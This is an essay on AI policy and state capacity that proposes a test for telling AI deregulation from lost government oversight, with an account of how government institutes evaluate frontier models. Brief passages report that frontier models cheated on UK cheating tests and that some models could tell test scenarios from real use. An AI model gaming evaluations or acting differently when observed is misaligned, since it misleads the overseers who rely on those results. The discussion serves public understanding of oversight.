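# Retained state capacity as a test separating AI deregulation from loss of oversight

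## What the test asks and which government functions it counts

The retained-capacity test is a proposed way to tell whether a government that loosens its rules on artificial intelligence is simply regulating less (deregulation) or is losing track of what AI developers are doing (loss of oversight). Loss of oversight can also happen without any rule change. The test is based on state capacity, political scientists' term for a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do, as distinct from how much it decides to do.

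The test asks whether a government that repeals an AI rule can still oversee AI. Suppose two governments repeal the same requirement that developers check their most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The first keeps the officials who reviewed those checks, still receives reports when something goes wrong, and can still demand a company's records. The second dismisses those officials and lets the reports stop. The legal change is the same, but if a new model turned out a year later to help amateurs break into hospital networks, the first government would probably know, or at least have somebody to ask, while the second would learn about it from the press.

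Under the test, relaxing AI rules counts as deregulation rather than loss of oversight if the government keeps its evaluation staff, incident reporting, information-gathering powers and technical expertise. No single author proposed the test in this form. It combines political scientists' distinction between the scope of a state and its strength, administrative lawyers' work on how agencies decay from within, and newer writing on what governments need to know about AI.

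### The four elements

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, before or after release. A government with staff who can run evaluations does not have to take the developer's word. In 2023 governments mostly had to rely on developers. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a 2023 plan for a testing body from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reported that the companies building advanced systems ran most evaluations of them, and that no outsider could verify the results. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a government evaluation in which the US testing body compared American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek and found DeepSeek's more susceptible to certain attacks.

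Incident reporting is a duty or practice of telling an authority about harmful or dangerous events involving an AI system. It lets a government learn about some of the problems that testers did not think to look for. California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act puts a similar duty on providers of the most capable models.

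An information-gathering power is broader than a reporting duty, which covers only the events that lawmakers named in advance. It is legal authority to compel a company to disclose facts, documents or access, and it matters most when the company is unwilling. Section 705 of the US Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president order an assessment of an industry and subpoena information from its firms where national defence requires it. The government carried out 17 such assessments between 2018 and 2024.

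The list counts technical expertise separately from evaluation staff, although the two overlap, because officials who never run a test still need to judge what its result is worth. British testers found that every frontier model they checked for cheating had cheated, according to TNW's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, though none has yet got past the manual review behind the published results. Someone who looked only at the scores would have taken them at face value. Governments find it hard to hire people with this sort of judgement. Egan and colleagues report that the best-paid post in the 2025 budget line covering the US testers had a salary of $164,000, while a place on OpenAI's evaluation team paid $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity.

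A government can lose these capacities in different ways. It loses staff and expertise when people resign, and it stops receiving reports if nobody has to send them. Its legal powers can expire even if every official stays.

### How a government evaluates a frontier model

Two bodies supply most of the evidence on the test. The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the AI safety summit it hosted. The same week, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a counterpart inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). Neither is a regulator. The British body has no responsibility for release decisions and described itself as "a supplementary layer of oversight" (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The American one works through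 voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, under the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

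The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) gives the fullest account of what testers do. Because a release date is often close, the team designs its experiments, reviews them and outlines its report before it gets access to the model. Once it has access, it runs automated tests. Some are sets of questions, and a language model grades the answers against a rubric written by human experts. Others give the model tools and a goal. In a "capture the flag" task, for instance, the model has to find a marker that the testers have hidden in a target computer system.

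If the automated results look worrying, specialists try to draw dangerous help out of the model, which the field calls red-teaming. In the most laborious method, the human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as a search engine. The difference matters for policy because a model that only repeats what any search would find adds little danger. The institute expected the automated tests to take a few days, a standard evaluation with some expert probing one to two weeks, and the full programme several weeks.

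The testers want to know the most a model could do for a skilled user. They can't learn this from the product that customers use, because the developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added filters. So the institute asks for a version without the refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off, permission to train the model further, and conversations with the engineers who know it best. Most leading American models are closed, meaning that they run behind interfaces the developer controls and nobody else holds the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so only the developer can grant these requests. Where a developer publishes the weights, testers can get the model without asking the developer. The US institute assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026.

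*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates how deeply evaluators can get into the model, how much the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Depth ranges from black-box access, where testers send queries and read the answers, to grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, to white-box access, which opens all of them and allows further training. Shallow access tends to produce false negatives, where testers miss dangerous abilities the model has. Time can be the tightest limit. The British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which by the institute's own 2024 estimates is long enough for the automated tests and not much else.

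Developers have reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, lists theft of the model and leaks of intellectual property among the risks. Charnock and colleagues add the demands on staff time and the threat to launch dates. Even so, voluntary access can be extensive. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that nobody else outside the developers had seen, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

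A company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. Egan and colleagues say the arrangements "could end", and cite a frontier developer whose lawyers reportedly advised against working with the government on chemical, biological and nuclear assessments, for fear of liability and regulation. An evaluation team that depends on a company's goodwill will have the least access when the company has the most to hide. I think this is the best reason for the test to count information-gathering powers separately from staff.

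Better access would not remove every difficulty. In a 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's models, the AI Security Institute found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when prompted. This leaves open whether they behave differently when nobody is testing. The institute does not certify any model as safe, and considers the science too young for that.

### A rule, a power and the knowledge to use it

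A government can lose a rule, the legal power to make or enforce rules, or the knowledge to use that power well, without losing the others. Arguments about AI deregulation often treat these losses as one. Within nine months, the United States lost the rule and the legal power but kept at least some of the knowledge.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report regularly to the government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement, but a later president could still have used the act to impose it again. Congress let the act's authorisation lapse on 30 September 2025 and had not renewed it by 1 November. The Commerce Department's evaluators kept working throughout. Someone who looked only at the rescinded order would date the loss to January, someone who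 looked at legal power would date it to the end of September, and someone who counted evaluators might say that no loss had occurred.

The test as stated requires all four elements, so the lapse of a major information power should count against the United States however active its evaluators were. It is less clear whether one missing element is enough to turn deregulation into loss of oversight, and the one-sentence version of the test does not assign weights to the elements.

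An agency that lacks technical knowledge fails differently from one that lacks legal power. An agency with subpoena power but no engineers can collect documents that nobody on its staff understands. Engineers who can't issue subpoenas may understand a danger but be unable to get the records that would prove it, let alone stop a release.

The test makes sense only for functions that a government still wants to be able to perform, as airline deregulation shows. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled American fares, routes and entry to the market. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its safety mandate and went on enforcing it. Egan and colleagues use the episode to argue that safety standards and open competition can coexist, and on safety it does look like deregulation with capacity intact. On fares, Congress deliberately removed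 the regulator along with the rules. A government that has decided never to set air fares again doesn't need people who know how to set them. For AI, the functions usually proposed for the test are those that address risks to national security and public safety.

### Seeing and acting

The closest thing to the test in recent policy writing is the CNAS framework of Egan and colleagues. They meant it as a plan for building capacity, and they share the Trump administration's worry about burdensome regulation, but their list of capacities is a useful check on the test's four elements. They want the federal government to be able to detect and understand emerging AI capabilities and risks (situational awareness), change policy quickly when those risks call for it (policy agility), and contain a serious AI incident and learn from it (incident response).

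Nearly everything in the retained-capacity test falls under situational awareness, since evaluators, experts, information powers and incident reporting all help a government see what is happening. Incident reporting is also the first step of incident response, but only the first, because a response also requires rehearsed plans and agencies that know whom to contact. None of the four elements covers policy agility, without which, Egan and colleagues write, "even perfect situational awareness is meaningless." A government could pass the test in full and still need two to three years to write a regulation, which they give as the typical time. By comparison, the length of software task that AI models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between Trump's January 2025 order on AI and the action plan it commissioned.

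I think that is too strong, since a government that sees a danger can at least warn hospitals or strengthen its own networks without passing any rule. But it does identify a gap in the test, which measures whether a government can still find out what is happening and assumes that it can then act.

The test is stricter than Egan and colleagues' proposal in one respect. They would rely on voluntary disclosure for now and have officials prepare a plan to compel disclosure in case that fails. Under the test, a government that can only request disclosure already lacks a required element.

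Writers on these questions fall into roughly four camps. Some hold that capacity marks a difference in kind, because a government that keeps it has chosen to do less and can choose again, while one that has lost it has fewer choices left. Others reply that expertise without legal power is not oversight, so a testing body that can test only when companies invite it may be mistaken for a safeguard. A third group sees government capacity as itself a risk, because officials equipped to inspect AI companies are also equipped to pressure them. A fourth doubts that the capacity has to belong to the state. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research already test frontier models, and if they can do the job, a government might dismiss its own testers without greatly reducing what the public knows about those models.

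## Narrowing what a state does and weakening what it can do

The best support for the view that capacity marks a difference in kind is the distinction between a state's scope and its strength, which the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama drew in *State-Building* (2004). Scope is the range of functions a state takes on, which may stop at defence and policing or extend to industrial policy and redistributing wealth. Strength is its ability to plan policies, carry them out and enforce its laws. Fukuyama plotted scope and strength as two axes of a graph because a government can change one without changing the other. Strength also varies from function to function. In Fukuyama's example, Egypt had an effective internal security service but could not process visa applications efficiently.

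AI policies fit on the same graph. Imagine a country whose law requires the government to test every frontier model before release. The government employs 100 evaluators for this, receives incident reports, and can demand records from any developer. The table shows four things the government might do next.

| What the government does | Scope | Strength | Result under the retained-capacity test |
|---|---|---|---|
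| Repeals the testing requirement and keeps everything else | Narrower | Unchanged | Deregulation |
| Keeps the requirement and dismisses 70 of the evaluators | Unchanged | Weaker | Loss of oversight |
| Repeals the requirement and dismisses all the evaluators | Narrower | Weaker | Loss of oversight |
| Repeals the requirement and hires 50 more evaluators to study models on their own initiative | Narrower | Stronger | Deregulation |

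The three repeals would look the same on a scale from more regulation to less, and the dismissals would not show up on it because the law did not change.

Fukuyama used the two axes to explain what went wrong with the economic reforms of the 1980s and 1990s. International lenders and the US government urged poorer countries to privatise, cut subsidies and deregulate. He agreed that many of these states were trying to do too much. But the reformers paid little attention to strength, and cuts meant to reduce scope often reduced strength too. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, rulers protected their patronage networks and cut the departments that did useful work. Fukuyama quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who had told formerly socialist countries simply to privatise and later admitted that the rule of law was probably more basic.

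This history only partly supports the argument for a difference in kind. If losing strength did harm that narrowing scope did not, then scope and strength are different things. But people who wanted to cut only scope kept cutting strength by accident, which suggests that a government may find it hard to cut one without the other.

### Information as the basis of capacity

The sociologist Michael Mann had already made a related distinction in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann's example of despotic power is a Red Queen who can have anyone beheaded, provided the person is within reach. A Roman emperor had almost unlimited despotic power but great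 difficulty reaching people who were out of his sight. A modern democratic government can't execute its opponents at will, but it can tax their wages at source. Mann thought Britain mobilised its society more fully in the Second World War than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union did, although British leaders had far less power to act alone.

Strength in Fukuyama's sense is close to infrastructural power, and Fukuyama's *What Is Governance?* (2013) uses Mann's term for it. Scope is less like despotic power, because a legislature can widen the state's scope by passing a dozen AI laws after ordinary public bargaining without freeing anyone in government from control. Mann's work therefore supports only part of the argument about AI. It gives reason to think that a state can know a great deal about society and act throughout it while its leaders remain answerable to others, but it is less informative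 about what happens when the number of rules falls.

Mann lists the state's store of information about its people among its infrastructural powers. Later scholars treated this information as the foundation of the other powers. James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), called a society "legible" to the extent that officials can read it through standard records such as censuses and land registers. The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang measured legibility using the ages recorded in national censuses since 1960. People who don't know their exact age tend to give a round one. If a census contains far more people aged 40 than 39 or 41, the state probably has poor records of its population.

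In *The Lay of the Land*, Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2016) define capacity as the strength of the causal link from a government's policies to the outcomes it wants. The resources the government uses affect how strong that link is. Nobody can observe a causal link directly, so they propose measuring resources instead, choosing those that serve many different policies and depend as little as possible on the preferences of whoever is in office. They call information the most important resource that states use. Their historical data cover 85 states and record whether each had a reliable census, a permanent statistics agency and regular statistical yearbooks.

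All four elements of the retained-capacity test belong to *r*. Evaluators improve the odds that whatever the government decides to do about a model will work, though testing the model doesn't itself make it safer. Evaluators are useful to governments with different policies, from strict licensing to simple warnings.

Most of the evidence that information strengthens other kinds of state capacity comes from research on taxation. *No taxation without informational foundation*, which combines cross-national statistics with case studies of Argentina and Chile, finds that states with accurate information about their people and economies raise revenue more effectively. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), a study of the cadaster, or land register, that France compiled under Napoleon, argues more cautiously that the benefits of such knowledge may stay local when politics is unstable. An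 AI testing body could have a similar problem if its findings stay within the office that produced them.

### A free-market version

Someone who wants very little AI regulation can accept everything so far. The economist Tyler Cowen named this position "state capacity libertarianism" in Marginal Revolution's *What libertarianism has become and will become* (2020). Cowen argues that markets are very powerful but need a strong state to maintain and extend them, and that a strong state is different from a very large or tyrannical one. He thinks Denmark should have a smaller government but is still among the freer and more secure places in the world. He attributes many American failures to too much regulation, and many others to a government that can't fix traffic congestion or run a workable immigration court system.

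Cowen was not writing about AI, but he does call for effective laws on intellectual property and the internet, while adding that he is not calling for massive regulation of large technology companies. Applied to AI, his position would support the policy in the table's last row, under which the state removes a requirement and hires more people who understand the technology. In *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"*, Hammond (2020) describes the people drawn to state capacity libertarianism as supporters of growth and markets who think capitalism works better alongside high-quality government.

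Econlib's *State Capacity Versus Libertarianism*, a libertarian critique, complains that Cowen makes eleven assertions and hardly argues for any of them. The criticism is fair, since Cowen's post is a list of propositions. Cowen also concedes that rapid increases in state capacity can be very dangerous, giving pre-war Germany and Japan as examples, and this concession matters for AI. The post establishes that the distinction between a capable state and a large one is not a disguised plea for more rules, but it offers much less evidence that a government can shrink and become more capable at the same time.

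### How an agency can lose capacity under unchanged law

The table's second policy, which keeps the rule but removes the staff, is called structural deregulation in American administrative law. In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs (2021) use the term for a president's systematic undermining of an agency's ability to do the work Congress gave it. They contrast it with substantive deregulation, which weakens or repeals particular rules and policies.

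Structural deregulation has five targets: an agency's staffing, leadership, resources, expertise and reputation. Freeman and Jacobs (2025), in *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*, found examples of each in the first weeks of President Trump's second term. The administration urged two million civil servants to resign. It removed members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which left both without the quorum required for most of their formal work. It froze spending, and it moved senior Justice Department lawyers from environmental enforcement to immigration, where their experience was of little use. The president called the leaders of the US foreign aid agency "radical lunatics". An agency with a bad reputation has more trouble recruiting staff and getting support for its budget.

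Repealing a rule usually takes time, because an agency must follow procedures that make the decision public and allow people to challenge it in court. A later administration can restore the rule through the same procedures. Structural deregulation can happen faster and in small steps, none of which looks like a decision to disable an agency. It is also harder to reverse, because departing staff take their experience and knowledge of how the agency works with them.

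This contrast usually holds, but governments can narrow it. The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025) reports that in an October 2025 memo, the White House office that reviews regulations told agencies to quickly withdraw rules that were plainly unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions, and sharply shortened its own review times. In the article's assessment, the memo puts speed ahead of durability. For AI, the contrast was weak from the start because the Biden reporting requirement rested on an executive order, which a new president could end with a signature and no public consultation.

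American courts have few ways to stop structural deregulation. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute under which people challenge agency decisions, exempts matters of agency management and personnel from its rulemaking requirements, and courts generally treat the president as exempt from the act. The Constitution obliges the president to execute the laws faithfully, but it isn't clear that a judge could enforce this as a duty to keep agencies working. Freeman and Jacobs also review the statutes that protect civil servants, limit temporary appointments and stop presidents from withholding money, and conclude that a determined president can work around them.

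Congress has more power than the courts but is often less willing to use it. The repeal of a rule is a definite act that opponents can object to, but a year of unfilled vacancies may go unnoticed until the agency misses something. Partisan gridlock makes a response even less likely. Freeman and Jacobs still put most of their hope in Congress. They propose remedies ranging from safeguards that legislators write into statutes in advance to oversight after the damage has begun. They admit that all of these remedies face serious political obstacles and have significant drawbacks.

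Freeman and Jacobs may have underrated the courts. By mid-February 2025 federal judges had temporarily blocked the domestic spending freeze, paused the resignation offer and suspended dismissals at the foreign aid agency, and Freeman and Jacobs conceded that they had perhaps been too gloomy. These were early orders, open to appeal, and one judge found that the administration had defied the order on spending. Even if a court orders an agency to take people back, that may not undo the loss if the best of them have already found other jobs.

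Structural deregulation is the closest scholarly concept to loss of oversight under the retained-capacity test, but the two differ in ways that matter for AI, including in how they treat motive. Kovacs (2021), in *From Presidential Administration to Bureaucratic Dictatorship*, a response to Freeman and Jacobs's original article, points out that they drop an assumption common in earlier work, that presidents act in good faith to make agencies better at their jobs. Their concept is about presidents who set out to incapacitate an agency, while the retained-capacity test applies regardless of motive. If a government's AI evaluators all leave for better salaries at the companies they used to test, the government has lost its ability to evaluate models even though nobody attacked the agency.

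Freeman and Jacobs's argument also differs from the retained-capacity test because it depends on who makes the decision. They object to a president disabling, without Congress, what Congress created, but say they don't oppose deregulation or smaller agencies as such. If Congress voted to abolish an AI testing body, their constitutional objection would disappear, but the closure would still count as a loss under the test. Their objection is also weaker when a department set up the body on its own initiative, since closing it doesn't defy any instruction from Congress. The test therefore needs a reason, separate from their legal argument, why losing the capacity is bad even when the people who give it up have the right to do so.

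### Whether scope and strength move together

Fukuyama's graph shows that scope and strength are different ideas, but a government may still be unable to change one without affecting the other. Height and weight are different too, and children still get heavier as they grow taller.

Taxation gives the best evidence that a state can narrow what it does without weakening what it can do. Fukuyama observes that the United States proved in both world wars that it could collect far more tax than it does in peacetime. The lower peacetime rate reflects a choice about the size of government and is little evidence of what the state could collect if it had to. To pass the retained-capacity test, a government that deregulates AI must likewise remain able to do more than it does. However, tax offices keep their skills in use between wars by collecting a smaller amount every year with much the same forms,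 records and staff. An office that checked whether AI developers had met a testing requirement has no such routine work to maintain its skills after the requirement is removed.

*Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), a study of colonial Mexico, describes how a change in what a state does can alter its reasons for gathering information. Central rulers who knew little about local wealth often governed through powerful local elites, which meant giving up revenue and control. While they did so, a census or a new tax office brought them little immediate benefit. Once they replaced the elites with their own agents, they had reason to invest in information, because it let them monitor those agents. A government that leaves AI safety to the developers is in some ways like a ruler who governs through local elites. It has less use for its own evaluators, and they are easy to cut when money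 is short.

The comparison is limited because the rulers of colonial Mexico wanted information mainly for revenue and control over their agents, while a modern government has other uses for AI evaluations. Its armed forces buy AI systems, its intelligence services want to know what foreign models can do, and its own networks need protection from attack. When the US institute compared American models with DeepSeek's, it was not enforcing any rule. Evaluators whose work serves these purposes are more likely to outlast a repeal than staff who only checked compliance.

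A government might also want less capacity. Ma and Rubin (2017) study imperial China, where an absolute ruler could promise not to confiscate people's property but could not bind himself to it. They argue that keeping the administration weak could solve the problem, since people can more easily believe a ruler who lacks the means to find and seize their wealth. An AI company may similarly doubt a government that promises light regulation while keeping a large staff of inspectors. Democracies have constitutions and courts to make their promises credible, so they need deliberate weakness less than an emperor did. But the argument explains why some people who want fewer AI rules might also want fewer people able to write and enforce them.

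A state's strength can also affect its scope. Mann calls despotic and infrastructural power analytically independent, but adds that in practice a state with more infrastructural power tends to make more binding rules, which makes despotic power over individuals and marginal groups more likely. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) suggests that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime. On this account, a government that keeps its AI evaluators makes future AI rules more likely, so a company that opposes such rules has reason to care now whether the government keeps them.

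A further difficulty is that a single law can add to both a state's scope and its strength. Two of the test's four elements, incident reporting and information-gathering powers, usually take the form of legal rules. A law that makes developers report serious incidents widens the state's scope by giving officials a new function and companies a new burden. It also adds to the state's strength, because officials learn things they would not otherwise know. Repealing that law necessarily reduces both. Freeman and Jacobs would classify the repeal as substantive deregulation, along with legal interpretations that shrink an agency's authority, but under the retained-capacity test it would count as loss of oversight.

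A supporter of the test can answer by separating rules about conduct from rules about disclosure. Conduct rules require a developer to do certain things before it releases a model, or forbid the release, while disclosure rules require it to report certain information to the government. A government could then repeal any number of conduct rules and still pass the test, as long as it kept the disclosure rules. This is workable, but the test loses some of its neutrality because it now requires a minimum amount of regulation. A deregulator who considers reporting duties a burden that should be removed will not accept that minimum as a neutral definition.

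The claim of a difference in kind is therefore strongest for staff and expertise, which a government can keep or lose under any set of rules, and weakest for duties and powers that are themselves rules. Even in their own area, Freeman and Jacobs accept in a footnote to *Structural Deregulation* that an extreme campaign of repealing rules may at some point converge with an attack on the agency, although they keep the two concepts separate. Every evaluator may still be at work on the day of a repeal, but if the repeal has removed the main reason for paying them, the effect will appear over several budgets. Anyone who applies the test only once, when the rule changes, will tend to find more deregulation and less loss of oversight than there is.

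### How to measure capacity

Whether an agency has kept its capacity is a hard factual question. Fukuyama groups the usual ways of judging a government's quality under procedures, capacity, outputs and autonomy.

Procedural measures record how a bureaucracy runs, for instance whether it hires and promotes on merit. They are fairly easy to check, but an agency can recruit on merit and still perform badly. Capacity measures cover inputs, namely an agency's resources and its officials' training. Fukuyama credits better-educated staff with much of the improvement in developing countries' central banks since the debt crises of the 1980s.

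Fukuyama rejects output measures, which judge a government by results such as literacy or public health, because results depend on much besides the government. The Coleman Report, a study of American schools in the 1960s, found that pupils' families and friends affected their achievement much more than public spending on education did. Holt and Manning (2014), in *Fukuyama Is Right about Measuring State Quality*, describe a continuing dispute with scholars who would judge governments by results. Fukuyama's caution seems right for AI oversight, since a year without a serious AI accident might be due to capable officials, or equally to careful developers or good luck.

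Autonomy is the freedom officials have to decide how to do their work. Fukuyama proposes judging an executive branch by its capacity and autonomy together. He thinks this explains why reformers tell poor countries to limit officials' discretion and rich countries to extend it. Both pieces of advice can be right, because discretion is safer with well-trained professionals than with poorly trained or corrupt officials.

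In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman make the most ambitious attempt to measure state capacity. They divide it into extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (keeping order) and administrative capacity (running policies and services), and expect the three to support one another. Because capacity can't be observed directly, they use a statistical method to estimate the level that best fits 21 indicators, treating each as an imperfect sign of capacity. The resulting index covers 1960 to 2015, according to Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023).

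An index like this can compare Chile with Argentina, but it can't show whether a particular AI testing body still works. Its data stop too early, and a national figure averages over agencies that may differ greatly. Fukuyama mentions Brazil's "islands of excellence", well-run agencies that a national average would hide, and a project by Bersch, Praça and Taylor that measured capacity separately in more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies. The retained-capacity test needs evidence about individual agencies or smaller units within them, since the relevant office may be a few dozen people inside a department of thousands.

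Simple measures also mix the size of a state with its ability, which the scope-and-strength distinction is supposed to keep apart. The economist Bryan Caplan raises this problem in Bet On It's *The Underbelly of State Capacity*. Researchers often measure state capacity by tax revenue per person, but a state may collect a lot of tax because it is good at collecting or because its voters want a large government.

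Headcount and budget can overstate or understate an AI agency's capacity, though they are the most tempting measures because governments publish them. Fukuyama cites Judith Tendler's work on a poor state in northeast Brazil whose government got very good results with few resources. Freeman and Jacobs describe several ways to weaken an agency with almost no change to its payroll, such as a president keeping it occupied with busywork or ignoring its experts. In 2025, the removal of a handful of people from the labour relations board and the employment commission stopped most of the formal work of both agencies.

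Better evidence of an AI testing body's capacity would include how many evaluations it finishes before a model's release, how much access it has to the model, and how many of its staff have run such tests before. It would also include autonomy, because a testing body might lose the freedom to choose which models it examines or to publish an unwelcome result without any change to its number of posts or its budget.

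## Keeping the ability to regulate later

A legislature may have every right to close its AI testing body, so anyone who objects has to explain what the country would lose. The usual answer in AI policy is that it would lose the ability to change its policy later. Winter and Bullock (2026) develop this answer most fully in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building up the staff, information and legal powers that would let them regulate well if they ever had to.

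Their argument starts from four assumptions:

1. There is a real chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm will come of them, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight sooner or later.
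4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock leave the defence of the ten-year forecast to others. Bullock (2026), in a shorter restatement, says that even a small chance of such systems is enough for the argument.

Winter and Bullock spend more effort on the claim that some oversight is unavoidable, because libertarians such as Adam Thierer would confine government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. They share much of this suspicion of regulators, blaming excessive regulation for making nuclear power uncompetitive, and they think the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. But nobody, they say, would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely, and a government would find it just as hard to leave an AI system of similar military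 value unregulated. The comparison supports only the conclusion that some rule will be necessary at some point. A general-purpose model, unlike a bomb, has thousands of uses, and the comparison gives little help in deciding which of them to regulate.

They answer people who want strict rules now by saying that governments are bad at predicting technology. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, the legislature would have needed another bill to correct the threshold.

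### Why waiting takes preparation

If early rules are likely to be wrong and hard to undo, a government has reason to wait. But it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and draft legal powers that are both flexible and lawful. Winter and Bullock conclude that if a government starts preparing only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably finish too late. It may also panic and write rules that hurt the industry without protecting anyone.

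Strict regulators need the same preparation. In the Lawfare interview *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed the risk that Europe's precautionary approach produces rules without the expertise to enforce them.

The most important factual claim in the argument is the lead time for building state capacity, which Winter and Bullock give only in general terms, as "years". Britain's testing body published lessons from its own evaluations the year after its launch, so this estimate may be too pessimistic for a well-funded testing team. It is more plausible for new legal powers, which a legislature must approve.

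### What Winter and Bullock would build

Winter and Bullock put information first on their list. They distinguish transparency requirements, which make companies publish facts about their models, from reporting requirements, which make companies send facts to an agency in confidence. Publication lets academics and campaigners check what a company says about itself, while confidential reports can cover trade secrets and dangerous details. Winter and Bullock want both and consider the burden small. They estimate that a federal reporting rule that the government has since abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Auditors would then check whether a company's safety policies are adequate and whether the company follows them.

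Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks. Winter and Bullock want a federal law that protects whistleblowers who warn about serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They think a company could probably have released a similar model to the public without warning and without breaking any law.

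They also want governments to evaluate models themselves. They would begin in the United States by giving the Commerce Department's testing body a basis in law, more money and a wider mandate. They call hiring the most important factor. They say governments should employ more experts than current work requires, to have a reserve for emergencies, and could supplement them with a "reserve corps" from industry.

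The items listed so far match the four elements of the retained-capacity test, and the remaining ones go beyond them. Agencies and allied governments should set up secure ways to share what they learn. Companies should protect their model weights, since a government can't control how people use a model that a foreign power has stolen. Legislators should let agencies update definitions such as "frontier model", and should consider if-then commitments, which are rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs.

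Finally, Congress should hold off on broad preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law on the same subject, until it has decided on a federal approach. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium because Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023) and so would probably neither have repealed it nor replaced the state rules.

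A government that kept every evaluator and legal power it had in 2024 would pass the retained-capacity test but still fall far short of what Winter and Bullock think it needs. They also count reporting duties as capacity, and defend them by arguing that compliance costs companies very little, which a deregulator can at least check.

The "radical" in the title refers to money. In the newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark of Anthropic quotes their view that governments should spend "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that even a 95% chance of wasting the money would be acceptable, given what is at stake in the other 5%. On its own, this reasoning would justify almost any precaution, including the strict rules they oppose. They avoid that result by treating harm to innovation as a separate and serious limit, so the argument supports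 only measures that don't hinder innovation.

They also don't think that state capacity makes every repeal safe. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), which announced the essay, concedes that some forms of deregulation carry genuine risks.

### Others who want light rules and a capable state

The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026), a think-tank commentary on Mythos, takes a similar middle position in its title. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) uses a post by Dean Ball, then a senior fellow at the foundation, to set out the difficulty: the case against broad rules written in advance is strong, but AI systems are becoming highly capable. Ball had told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", and he also thought it very likely that some form of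 superintelligence would arrive in under 20 years. Anyone who believes both has good reason to want a government that can react competently.

The most detailed plan for the US institute comes from OpenAI, whose models the institute tests. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) called on policymakers to make the institute permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computers. Once the institute had enough expertise, the law would require the most capable models to go through its evaluation before release. The institute could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty, so an institute with too few staff to meet the deadline would lose its chance to examine the model before the public got it.

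OpenAI also accepts annual audits and mandatory incident reports in exchange for federal preemption of state laws on the same risks. In July, OpenAI's head of global affairs again asked for "durable federal capacity" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House draft bill from Rep. Obernolte's office, has sections on the institute, transparency, independent audits and whistleblowers.

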